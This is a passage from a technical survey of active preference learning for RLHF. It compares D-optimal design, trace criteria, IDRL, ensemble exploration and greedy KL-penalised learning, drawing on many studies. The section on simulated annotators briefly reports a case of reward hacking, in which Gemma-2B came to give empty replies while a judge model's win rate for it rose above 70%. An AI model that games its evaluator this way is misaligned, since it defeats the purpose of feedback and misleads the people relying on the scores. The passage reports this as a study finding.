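where r(y) is its reward. Substituting this into the objective shows that the loss from using another policy π̂ is exactly τ times the KL divergence of π̂ from π*, averaged over prompts.

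When rewards are linear in the features, the rest takes three steps. First, let e be the error in the reward weights. For small errors, the KL divergence is about eᵀMe/(2τ²), where M is the covariance matrix of the features of the answers that π* would write to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The loss is therefore about eᵀMe/(2τ). Second, after n labels, the covariance of e is about H⁻¹/n, where H is again the Fisher information per query. Third, averaging over e gives an expected loss of about

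tr(MH⁻¹)/(2τn),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Han and colleagues replace H with V, the average of x xᵀ over the queries, which changes the result by at most a constant factor if reward differences are bounded. Their design minimises tr(MV⁻¹).

This trace is half the average of xᵀV⁻¹x over pairs of answers drawn at random from the best policy. G-optimality instead uses the largest value over all candidates, including answers the final model would never write.

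Suppose each query measures one of two features, and the final model's answers vary ten times as much in the first as in the second. A D-optimal design divides the queries equally. The trace criterion divides them in proportion to that variation, so about 91% go to the first feature. The D-optimal design would need 67% more labels to reach the same expected loss.

With a KL penalty, the loss falls as 1/n, whereas the bound of Scheid and colleagues falls as 1/√n. Their policy always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, so a tiny error in θ can change which answer it picks. Under the KL penalty, the answer probabilities change smoothly with θ, and a small error causes a loss proportional to the square of the error.

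Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the loss, both proportional to the trace divided by n. The lower bound applies to any method of learning from the labels, with the loss averaged over a prior on θ*. In the linear case, the constant in the upper bound includes the number of features, and with ten features and 95% confidence the bounds differ by a factor of at least 3,200, although they describe the bounds as matching. The approximate calculation above has no separate factor for the number of features, so the one in the upper bound probably comes from the method of proof.

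M depends on the best policy, which the developer is still trying to find, so Han and colleagues use the starting model's answers instead. They prove that the resulting design is close to the best one if the starting model is close enough to π*, but the theorem gives no usable figure for how close. A strong KL penalty makes it more plausible that the two are close enough. If training is meant to change the model's behaviour greatly, the starting model is a poor guide to which answers will matter.

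In simulations that satisfied all the assumptions, the design based on the starting model did almost as well as one based on π*. A design that compared the answers the starting model was most likely to write did badly. Han and colleagues also tested their method against Dope, the unweighted D-optimal method, on problems with 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. The trace design had a loss 4% to 44% smaller than Dope's, depending on the number of labels. This is the most direct evidence that the trace criterion improves on D-optimality, but it comes from only five randomly generated problems.

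The two experiments with real language models used weaker baselines, and neither included a D-optimal design. In the first, the researchers trained GPT-2-large on 175 comparisons to write positive film reviews. The trace design achieved a better trade-off between positive sentiment and KL divergence than taking the first 175 prompts, or the first two of eight answers. In the second, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on half or 60% of Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons. GPT-4.1 chose the model's answers more often when the trace design had selected the data than when the data were the first half or 60% of the dataset. Because this baseline was not a random sample, some of the gain could come from the order of the dataset.

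### Separating the policies that might be best

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) ignores information that does not help to choose a policy. In its introductory example, a robot has four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it does not know. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A learner that tried to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

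Their algorithm, IDRL, first uses Thompson sampling to find several policies that might be best. It then picks the two whose difference in value is most uncertain, and makes the query expected to give the most information about this difference. The query need not involve either policy.

In the linear case, let u be the difference between the two policies' average features. The uncertainty about their difference in value is uᵀV⁻¹u, and a query with feature difference x reduces it by

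(uᵀV⁻¹x)² / (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x).

Suppose V has 5 and 1 on its diagonal, and either Ideal or A is the best crossing in every draw. These two differ by one unit of clearance, so u = (0, 1) and the uncertainty is 1. The table doesn't account for how predictable each answer is.

| Query | Increase in log det V | Reduction in uncertainty about Ideal and A |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal and C | 1.76 | 0.69 |
| B and C | 1.61 | 0.80 |
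| A and B | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| A and C | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| Ideal and A | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Ideal and B | 0.59 | 0 |

IDRL would compare B and C because they differ only in clearance, by two units, even though neither could be the best crossing. A D-optimal learner would compare Ideal and C, which is almost as good here. Comparing Ideal and B scores completely differently under the two criteria. That comparison measures only speed, so it cannot help to choose between Ideal and A.

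IDRL also treats near-ties differently from Zhao and Jun's methods. Lindner and colleagues considered maximising information about which policy is best, but rejected this partly because it would use queries to distinguish policies of almost equal value. IDRL instead chooses queries to estimate the difference in value, so it stops using queries to distinguish two policies once it has established that they are about equally good.

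The clearest test used simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated individual short clips of movement instead of comparing them. The table shows the regret of the final policy after 20 ratings. "Information about the reward" means always querying the clip with the most uncertain rating, which for this model is also the greedy D-optimal choice.

| How the learner chose clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
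|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Seeking information about the whole reward function did no better than choosing queries at random. It spread them over the entire corridor, while IDRL began querying near the robot's starting position and moved on as the policy improved. IDRL found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function.

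IDRL's advantage varies with the task. In a simple driving simulator, where people would compare whole trajectories, it was only slightly better than information gain. On a set of standard movement tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than random selection on a few tasks. It also took much longer to run. With 20 updates, the corridor experiments took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods.

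Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward function for use in other environments. If the kitchen in their example were rearranged so that the robot could reach the pear, the robot would have to start asking questions again.

### What each method must know

The D-optimal learner would already have asked about the pear, but it would also have asked about foods that no kitchen will contain. A learner that knows something about how the reward function will be used can do better. Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply a function f that measures how similarly two reward functions behave in the situations that matter. The learner picks the query that it expects will make two reward functions drawn from its updated beliefs most similar under f. If people give feedback in a simulator but the reward function is meant for a real robot, f can compare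 how two reward functions evaluate the real robot's trajectories. For one choice of f, the method reduces to ordinary information gain. In tests that included a simulated assistive robot and real language data, the method was up to 85% better than information gain at learning reward functions that transfer to new settings.

Each refinement of D-optimality relies on additional knowledge, which can be wrong.

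| Method | What the learner needs before it chooses |
|---|---|
| Unweighted D-optimality | The features of the candidate pairs |
| D-optimality with Fisher weights | The features and an estimate of θ* |
| Uncertainty sampling | The features and an estimate of θ* |
| Greedy score of Zhao and Jun | An estimate of θ*, reliable interval widths and a list of the preferences to predict |
| Trace criterion of Han and colleagues | Typical prompts and a model whose answers resemble the final model's |
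| IDRL | Beliefs about the reward, the environment of use and an RL oracle |
| Method of Ellis and colleagues | Beliefs about the reward and a measure of similar behaviour in later use |

LRPO-OD already has most of what IDRL needs, since it also finds its policies by random draws. Its pairs come from policies that might be best, so they are less likely to differ in ways that don't affect any decision. D-optimality therefore probably wastes fewer queries on these pairs than it would on a list of all possible pairs. LRPO-OD could easily use IDRL's criterion instead of the determinant to select from the stored pairs, but the regret bound would then need a new proof, because the existing one uses the ratio of det W to det V to limit the harm from outdated draws.

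## What happens with language models and human annotators?

The formulas for V and H assume fixed features, which neural reward models don't have. They also assume independent answers, which people probably don't give when they see the same question twice.

### Uncertainty in a neural network

The simplest remedy is to treat only the last layer of the reward model as unknown, so that its inputs are the features and its weights are θ. Shen and colleagues do this, but they retrain the whole network after every batch of answers. This changes the features of earlier queries, so the learner has to recompute H. Another problem is that there can be more features than answers. With 4,096 features and 1,000 answers, there are at least 3,096 directions that no query has measured. V equals λ in all of them, so the learner can't use V to choose between them.

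A learner could instead allow for uncertainty in every layer. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests replacing x with the gradient of the predicted reward difference, which measures how much the prediction would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. For a linear reward, this gradient is x. But for a network with nine billion weights, the matrix would have about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the learner could store only a rough approximation, such as the diagonal. *ActiveDPO* (2025) uses the language model itself as the reward model and justifies its selection rule with the neural tangent kernel, a theory in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights.

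Randomised exploration needs random draws of the reward function, but *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) notes that exact draws are intractable for nearly all reward models of this size. A common substitute is an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights and train on the same answers. Their predictions agree where the answers determine the reward and differ elsewhere. An epistemic neural network generalises the ensemble by taking an extra input z and returning a different plausible reward function for each value of z. In an ensemble, z is the member's number. Picking z at random replaces the draw of θ̃, and the variance over z of the predicted reward difference replaces xᵀV⁻¹x.

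### Ten small networks

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this with Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google. The model wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and the learner picked two for comparison. Its reward model consisted of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano's last-layer features, which stayed fixed. They compared four ways of picking the pair:

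- Passive exploration takes two answers at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers with a high estimated reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair for which the predicted probability of winning varies most across the ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling picks two networks at random and compares their favourite answers. If the favourites are the same, it redraws the second network up to 30 times, then falls back on a random answer.

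With about 3,000 queries, double Thompson sampling matched what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it keeps seeking information about answers already known to be poor, which is also the main objection to D-optimality. The experiment did not train the language model. At the end, the reward model picked the best of 100 new answers to each prompt.

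All ten networks train on the same labels, which probably makes the ensemble too confident. Suppose, in a linear model with numerical rewards and noise of variance 1, that each member starts from its own random weights, drawn with variance 1/λ, and training penalises the squared distance from them. In a direction where V has eigenvalue v, the members' estimates have variance λ/v², whereas a correct posterior distribution has variance 1/v. With λ = 1 and ten measurements of unit length in that direction, v is 11, and the ensemble's standard deviation is 0.09 instead of 0.30. Adding different random noise to each member's labels would correct this. The ensemble's narrow spread did less harm here than it might have, because double Thompson sampling always compares two different answers.

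### Efficient Exploration at Scale

Two years later, Asghari, Chute and colleagues trained the language model as well (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026). They started from a version of Google's open model Gemma that has about nine billion parameters. The reward model used a copy of the same network with a new output section, or head, that returned a single reward. They added an ensemble of 100 members to the reward model, which they say increased the number of parameters by less than 5%. Each member sums the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the answers. The fixed networks make the members' predictions differ until training on the answers brings them closer together.

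For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. Every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that one answer in a pair beats the other, and the learner requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the largest variance across members. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", and the pair with the smallest was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

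When the uncertainty is small, the variance of a choice probability is approximately [p(1 − p)]² times the variance of the reward difference. D-optimal design with Fisher weights has only one factor of p(1 − p). If two reward differences are equally uncertain, D-optimal design scores a comparison with p = 0.5 about five times as high as one with p = 0.95, while the variance rule scores it 28 times as high. Asghari and colleagues call their method information-directed exploration, but unlike information-directed sampling, it does not weigh regret against information.

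The variance rule is infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in the earlier study. The new study did not test double Thompson sampling. Infomax may work better here because the language model improves during training, so fewer of its 16 answers are poor and infomax wastes fewer queries on them.

The study compared four learners, which Asghari and colleagues tuned separately:

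| Learner | Source of the answers | When the models change | Pair shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The initial language model | Once, after all the choices | Random |
| Periodic | The most recently retrained model | Every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | The current model | Every 64 choices | Random, from 16 answers |
| Information-directed | The current model | Every 64 choices | Largest variance, from 16 answers |

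Previously, online learners tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer.

The information-directed learner needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline learner's performance after 200,000. This measured tenfold reduction combines the benefits of continuous updating and better selection. Comparing the online and information-directed learners isolates the effect of selection fairly well, because the ensemble only chooses pairs and does not directly train the language model. The information-directed learner did better, but Asghari and colleagues show the difference only as a gap between two curves and do not say how many fewer choices it needed.

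A larger figure, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation. It says that a million choices would do the work of a billion, and nobody has trained a model on either number in this set-up. For each learner, Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b),

where w is the win rate against the initial model after n choices, and a and b are constants. The curve assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. For the saving to grow from ten at 20,000 choices to a thousand at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed learner as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving would be about 230. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used.

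### D-optimal design on language models

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* describes D-optimal design as particularly popular in this field, but neither Google study tested it. Shen and colleagues did, comparing eight selection methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with answers from three language models of two to eight billion parameters. In each round, the learner picked between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from a pool of about 20,000. D-optimal designs with Fisher weights did best and varied less between runs than the alternatives, which included an unweighted D-optimal design, uncertainty sampling, and a rule that picks the largest estimated reward difference. Shen and colleagues present the results as curves and do not state how many labels the designs saved.

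Estimated weights therefore helped here, unlike in the appendix to *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, probably because Shen and colleagues revise them after every batch.

Shen and colleagues also let the learner compare answers to different prompts, which improved every method. A reward model can easily compare a recipe with a poem, but people may find it odd to be asked which is better.

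*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies D-optimal design to DPO. It treats the last layer of the language model as linear and computes the Fisher information for that layer's weights. One version of the algorithm, ADPO, requests labels as it selects comparisons. The other, ADPO+, selects from comparisons that people have already labelled, which saves computation but not human effort.

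The first test of ADPO and ADPO+ used 65,536 artificial comparisons made from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 comparisons to match the largest prediction error of random selection with 32,768, which is over four times as many. This does not show that a learner could manage with a quarter of the labels, because ADPO+ had used all 65,536 labels to calculate its weights. ADPO, which had not, came second on this measure.

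The results with real language models were less clear. Kveton and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 on selections from 5,000 Nectar prompts. ADPO+ assigned higher probabilities to the preferred answers than the other methods did, but no method consistently picked the preferred answer more often. They attribute this to the many pairs of answers with similar quality. The test also left little room for the methods to differ, since any two selections of 4,096 prompts from 5,000 share at least 3,192.

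*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) reports a clearer reduction in labels. Its selective version of DPO did better than ordinary DPO with half as many. The algorithm it analyses limits the number of queries with an uncertainty threshold, much like Wu and Sun's, but the analysis does not cover the version used in the experiments.

### Random selection as a rival

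*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) found no consistent advantage for active selection over random selection. In the experiments, a language model wrote several answers to each prompt, an automated judge compared some of them, and DPO updated the model using those comparisons. The active learner picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated difference in reward. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the initial model's on harmlessness prompts, averaged over three runs.

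| Language model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 86% | 79% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% |
| Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 69% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 77% | 73% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 61% | 62% |
| Gemma-2B | Skywork | 74% | 73% |

Oh and colleagues argue that the current model's answers are already so varied and relevant that it can learn enough from a random sample. Each cycle of selection and training also took 181 seconds with active learning, compared with nine seconds with random selection. The extra three minutes matter much less when people take hours to answer than when a language model judge answers immediately.

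This is good evidence against the rule they tested but weak evidence against D-optimality. Pairs with large reward differences have predictable answers, so Fisher weights would make the learner less likely to choose them. For the robot, the tested rule would pick Ideal and C, a pair on which 98% of answers agree. A similar rule also performed worse than D-optimal design in the tests by Shen and colleagues.

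The active learner did have one advantage with weaker judges, because random selection sometimes made the model much worse. With a reward model called Beaver as the judge, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's scores on standard benchmarks by an average of ten percentage points, while active selection left them almost unchanged.

### Who gave the answers?

Most of these results rest on labels from other models:

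| Study | Who compared the answers | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward model based on Gemini Pro | The same reward model |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same reward model |
| Shen and colleagues | Open reward models | Open reward models |
| Kveton and colleagues (Nectar) | GPT-4, in the recorded rankings | The same rankings |
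| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 models | The same judges, and standard benchmarks |
| *Dual Active Learning* (PRISM) | People, in recorded scores | The same kind of scores |

A learner can score well with a simulated judge by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In one run by Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering. After 500 training steps, it gave empty replies to all 16 prompts they checked, yet its win rate according to Beaver had risen above 70%. Such failures are probably less likely with the larger simulators in the Google studies, but a win rate judged by the same model that supplied the labels would not reveal them.

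The simulators are only moderately accurate substitutes for people. The one used by Dwaracherla and colleagues matched about 75% of the recorded human choices in Anthropic's test data. It also samples its answers from the Bradley–Terry model, so its errors are exactly the kind built into the learner's model.

### Questions that people can answer

Fisher weights are largest for near-ties, which people may find hardest to judge, so a learner can waste queries on pairs that nobody can tell apart.

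Information gain partly accounts for this by separating the learner's uncertainty from the annotator's. For a yes-or-no question, it is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew θ*. For example, a learner might predict a 50% chance of either answer to two different questions. For the first question, half of the plausible reward functions give one option a 98% chance of winning and the other half give it 2%. For the second, they all give each option 50%. Uncertainty sampling scores the questions equally, but the information gain is 0.86 bits for the first, which a person could answer easily, and zero for the second.

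Erdem Bıyık and colleagues made this argument in *Asking Easy Questions* in 2019, and tested it in simulation and with human participants. Their questions were easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal, and the robot learned faster. The method works only if the learner's model of human error is roughly right. If the model overestimates how reliably people judge near-ties, maximising information gain will select too many of them.

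### Asking again

D-optimal designs often repeat their best comparisons, and each repeat adds to V as if it were new evidence. Dwaracherla and colleagues think that one person would rarely contradict themselves, and that most of the variation in answers therefore comes from differences between people. Their simulator gives the same answer twice only 62% of the time on average, as if each repeat were put to a different person.

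If the answers to a repeated question have correlation ρ, then n of them provide about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ = 0.5, fifty answers are worth about two, and a learner that relied on V would underestimate its standard error fivefold. A learner can reduce the correlation by sending each repeat to a different person.

Kveton and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only one label per prompt. Their guarantee then requires that the best remaining comparison is never much less informative than one the learner has already used. This condition fails badly in the earlier example with ten stored pairs. Once people have compared the two long pairs, asking about either again would be a hundred times as informative, measured by xᵀV⁻¹x, as asking about any short pair. Kveton and colleagues do not show how large this ratio can be in real data.

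### Annotators who want different things

Even with a new person for every question, pooled answers may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half of the people care only about speed, with θ = (2, 0), and the other half care only about clearance, with θ = (0, 2). The two features matter equally to the population. However, the weights that the learner estimates depend on which pairs it shows, even with unlimited answers:

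| Pairs shown | Weight on speed | Weight on clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal and B, B and C | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| A and B, A and C | 0.70 | 1.20 |

With the second set of pairs, people seem to care much more about clearance. A design that is efficient when everyone agrees can therefore give a biased result when people disagree. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should decide before collecting data whether they want to estimate the average preference, a group's preferences or an individual's, since these are different targets.

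*Dual Active Learning* assumes that everyone shares the same θ* but that some people follow it more reliably. Each annotator has a number b that multiplies the reward difference, like the decisiveness of the rater in PSPL, and which can vary by topic. A legal expert might have a high b for law and a low one for music. The learner chooses the comparison and the annotator together to maximise the determinant of the Fisher information.

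A less decisive annotator can be more informative than a more decisive one. An answer contributes b²p(1 − p) x xᵀ, where p now depends on b. For crossings A and B, whose rewards differ by 1, the factor b²p(1 − p) is 0.20 for b = 1, 0.42 for b = 2 and 0.17 for b = 5. For b = 10 it is below 0.01, because the annotator almost always prefers A and the learner finds out little about how much better A is. The factor is largest when b times the reward difference is about 2.4, where the annotator picks the better option 92% of the time. The learner should therefore send near-ties to decisive annotators and clearer comparisons to less decisive ones. This assumes that people make more mistakes when rewards are close. The learner could not estimate the size of the difference from mistakes caused by haste.

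In simulations that satisfied these assumptions, selecting comparisons reduced the average error in θ more than selecting annotators did. After 1,000 labels, the error was 3.3 with random selection, 2.2 when the design selected only annotators, 1.5 when it selected only comparisons and 1.25 when it selected both.

The experiment on PRISM gave a different result. It divided annotators into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, and gave each learner 5,000 labels. The fitted reward model then picked one of the two to four recorded answers to each question. The table shows the average score people had given the chosen answers.

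| Comparisons | Annotators | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | D-optimal | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Random | D-optimal | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Random | Random | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Unweighted D-optimal | Random | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| D-optimal | Random | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| APO | Random | 66.2 | 66.1 |

Choosing both together beat random selection by 1.0 and 0.5 points, and both differences were statistically significant. Choosing only the comparisons by D-optimal design did slightly worse than random selection. This is a stronger reason to doubt D-optimality than the results of Oh and colleagues, because the experiment tested the criterion itself on human judgements. The joint design also benefited from estimates of b for the combinations of group and topic, which the researchers made before active selection began and which would require labels in practice. They fixed b at 1 for the first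 topic in every group, which left 294 values to estimate. Since each record contains only one person's judgement, the learner could not get a second person's judgement of the same pair.

### Waiting for people

Human annotators, unlike simulated ones, do not reply at once, so a learner has to collect their labels in batches. Scheid and colleagues need only one batch because their design does not depend on the answers. Adaptive designs lose some accuracy as batches grow. In tests by Shen and colleagues, D-optimal selection worked better with small batches. In the simulations of *Dual Active Learning*, raising the batch size from 1 to 100 increased the error only from 1.25 to 1.35 and cut the computing time from 17 minutes to 18 seconds.

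Asghari and colleagues' learner updates both of its models after every 64 choices, so 20,000 choices take more than 300 batches. If people needed an hour for each batch, labelling would take 13 days around the clock. The offline learner needs ten times as many labels, but with enough annotators it could collect them all in an afternoon.

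## Is deliberate exploration needed at all?

The learners so far all explore deliberately, through random draws, optimism or a design. A greedy learner instead fits a reward function to the comparisons it has and acts as if the fit were correct. This could fail badly for the robot with the quick and careful policies, because a learner that settled on the wrong policy would only ever compare that policy with itself. But developers of language models usually penalise the model for moving away from the one they started with, which keeps its responses varied, and in some cases that variety is all the exploration the learner needs.

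### Greedy learning with a penalty

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a learner that receives random prompts and whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its objective is the one Han and colleagues use, expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, here called the reference policy π₀, but with 1/η in place of τ. A small η therefore means a strong penalty. (If rewards range over m units instead of one, η becomes m/τ.) The best policy again gives each answer y a probability proportional to

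π₀(y) exp(η r(y)).

In each round, the learner draws one answer from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and asks a person which is better. It refits the reward function by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that would be best if the fit were exact. Only this last step is greedy, because the answers are still sampled randomly.

Wu and colleagues prove that the regret of this learner grows like log T, whereas the bounds for RPO and similar methods, which have no penalty, grow like √T. Over a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000.

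The proof relies on a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, exp(ηr) lies between 1 and e^η. The best policy for any reward function therefore gives each answer between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference policy, or between 0.37 and 2.7 times for η = 1. Whatever the learner's current reward estimate, it keeps producing the answers that the true best policy would often produce, so human feedback keeps correcting the estimate for those answers.

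The penalty also keeps the loss from small reward errors small, as in Han and colleagues' analysis. The loss is at most η times the average squared error, so for η = 1 a reward error of 0.1 causes a loss of at most 0.01.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) gives a short version of the remaining argument. After t rounds, the average squared error on the answers shown so far is of order 1/t. An answer's probability differs by at most a factor of e^(2η) between any two policies the learner might use, so the error on the next policy's answers is at most e^(2η) times as large. Summing 1/t over T rounds gives about log T.

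### What the constant hides

The theorem of Wu and colleagues states a regret bound with a factor of e^η, but their proof gives 4η e^(2η+1). The table shows this factor for three values of η, along with the best policy for the four crossings. The reference policy produces each crossing a quarter of the time, and the rewards are rescaled to 1 for Ideal, 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C.

| η | Ideal | A | B | C | Reward lost compared with always choosing Ideal | Factor in the bound |
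|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 28% | 22% | 13% | 0.31 | 80 |
| 5 | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.09 | 1.2 million |
| 20 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.0000002% | 0.002 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

For η = 1, the guarantee is useful, but it measures regret against a policy that still produces the worst crossing 13% of the time, not against one that always chooses Ideal. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that a learner with logarithmic regret by this measure may not have low regret in the ordinary sense. For η = 5, the best policy is much better, but the bound is uninformative for the first million rounds.

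Wu and colleagues also cover preferences that do not come from any reward function, such as when people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The factor is then about 130,000 even for η = 1. Wang and colleagues later made it grow much more slowly with η.

Optimistic learners avoid the exponential factor. For K options with numerical rewards, Ji and colleagues prove a regret bound of order ηK log²T for one such learner and show that no method can do much better than ηK log T. Once η exceeds about √(T/K), the penalty has little effect and regret returns to order √(KT).

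Wang and colleagues compare greedy and optimistic learning for more general reward functions. Their greedy bound contains e^(2η) log T, while the optimistic bound instead contains the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of features in a linear model. Ignoring constants, over 10,000 rounds the greedy bound is lower for η below about 3 with 4,096 features, but only for η below 0.04 with ten features. Both bounds also contain the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, which grows with the number of features, so the greedy bound is also higher for larger models.

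The experiments are small but agree with this. With five features, six possible answers and η = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy and optimistic learners improved at almost the same rate, though the greedy one had slightly higher regret. Wang and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 on a problem with three prompts, three answers and numerical rewards. The greedy learner had much lower regret when η was small or moderate, and the optimistic learner overtook it as η grew. The two papers' results for small η may differ because an optimistic learner can explore too much, and Wu and colleagues set its exploration bonus by hand.

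### Good answers that the model rarely gives

Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy learning needs the exponential factor, but a simple example suggests some exponential growth is unavoidable. Suppose a prompt has a usual answer with reward 0 and an unusual one with reward 1, and the reference policy gives the unusual answer with probability e^(−η/2). For η = 20, that is once in 22,000 attempts. The best policy would give the unusual answer more than 99.99% of the time and have a value of about 0.5 after the penalty.

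A greedy learner that starts by treating the two answers as equally good behaves like the reference policy. It draws two answers per round, and the unusual one first appears after about 11,000 rounds on average. Until then, people compare the usual answer with itself, so the learner gains no information and loses about 0.5 per round. For η = 40, the average wait is more than 200 million rounds. An optimistic learner would assume the unseen answer was as good as possible and try it almost immediately.

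A strong penalty makes the unusual answer hardly worth finding, though it does not help the greedy learner find it. If the reference policy gives this answer once in 22,000 attempts and η is 1, even the best policy gives it only once in about 8,100. A learner that never discovers it then loses about 0.00003 per round.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* for online DPO, a greedy method that draws both answers from the current policy. For any η above 11.5, there is a two-answer problem and a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy the learner produces in the first ½e^(η/8) rounds is at least 1/8 worse than the best. For η = 100, that is about 134,000 rounds. This again happens because the reference policy rarely gives the better answer.

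Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of answers the reference policy has produced, leaving more probability for other answers. XPO's guarantee holds even if the reference policy rarely gives good answers. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched the performance of other versions of DPO while using much less preference data.

A policy covers an answer if it gives that answer with reasonable probability. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) describes an example without full coverage, where all the data come from a reference policy that never gives one of the three possible answers. DPO's training data therefore contain no information about that answer, and a policy can fit the data almost perfectly while still giving that answer. The KL penalty for doing so is infinite because the answer has zero probability under the reference policy.

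*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) summarises the result that offline DPO needs data covering every policy it might return, whereas online RLHF needs coverage only of policies near the reference. Online training samples the model's own answers, so the penalty can act on them directly. This stops the model from drifting towards answers nobody has checked, but it does not help the model discover good answers that it rarely gives.

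### Learning only which answer is best

A company may not need the whole policy, because it could have the model write several answers and show the user the one with the highest estimated reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) measures success this way, by temperature-zero regret, which is the reward lost by giving the answer that the learned reward function ranks highest instead of the best answer. This measure does not count reward lost on the answers shown to people during training.

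Kang proves that, by this measure, the total regret of greedy online learning stays below a constant, however long it runs. When all the answers come from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of labels. If the best answer is clearly better than the rest, the learner ranks it first once the learner's errors are small enough, and the probability of a larger error falls exponentially. These probabilities add up to a finite total over all rounds.

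The main assumption is that, under every reward function the learner considers possible, the best answer to each prompt beats all the others by at least some fixed margin. This is much stronger than assuming that the true reward function has a clear winner. With weights (1, 1), Ideal is the best of the four crossings, and with weights (1, −1), A is the best. Halfway between, at (1, 0), the two tie. The assumption therefore fails for a learner that considers all the weights in between possible. More generally, if the set of candidate reward functions has no gaps and satisfies the assumption, each prompt must have the same best answer under all of them, so the learner has nothing left to learn about which answer is best.

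Much of the result probably holds under the weaker assumption that only the true reward function has a margin. Any estimate within half that margin of the true function still ranks the right answer first. The probability of a mistake should therefore still fall exponentially on any given problem, but no single rate applies to all of them.

An exponential rate can also be slow. In the example with the unusual answer and η = 20, the probability that n pairs from the reference policy never include that answer is about e^(−n/11,000), which is still 91% after 1,000 labels. The bound for online learning has a similar weakness. With pairs of answers, it contains a factor of e^(8ηB), where B is the largest possible reward after subtracting the average for the prompt. For η = 3 and B = 1, this factor is more than 20 billion.

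The simulated results look far better than the bound. Kang used a problem like that of Wu and colleagues, with five features, six answers and η between 1 and 3. Averaged over 50 runs, the loss per round was almost zero well before round 100. However, the reference policy chose all six answers equally often, which covered the best one well. Kang also rejected 46 randomly generated problems before accepting one in which the best answer beat the second best by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The candidate reward functions included one that gives every answer the same reward, which breaks the margin assumption, as Kang acknowledges. The experiment shows that greedy learning can work very well on an easy problem, but does not test whether a learner that chose its comparisons would have needed fewer labels.

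### A prompt that random sampling misses

The results for greedy learning concern the average loss over random prompts. The loss at the worst prompt can be much larger. This happens in the example by Das and colleagues from the start, where the better answer's features differ from the worse one's by (1, 0) on every prompt except one, where they differ by (−½, √3/2).

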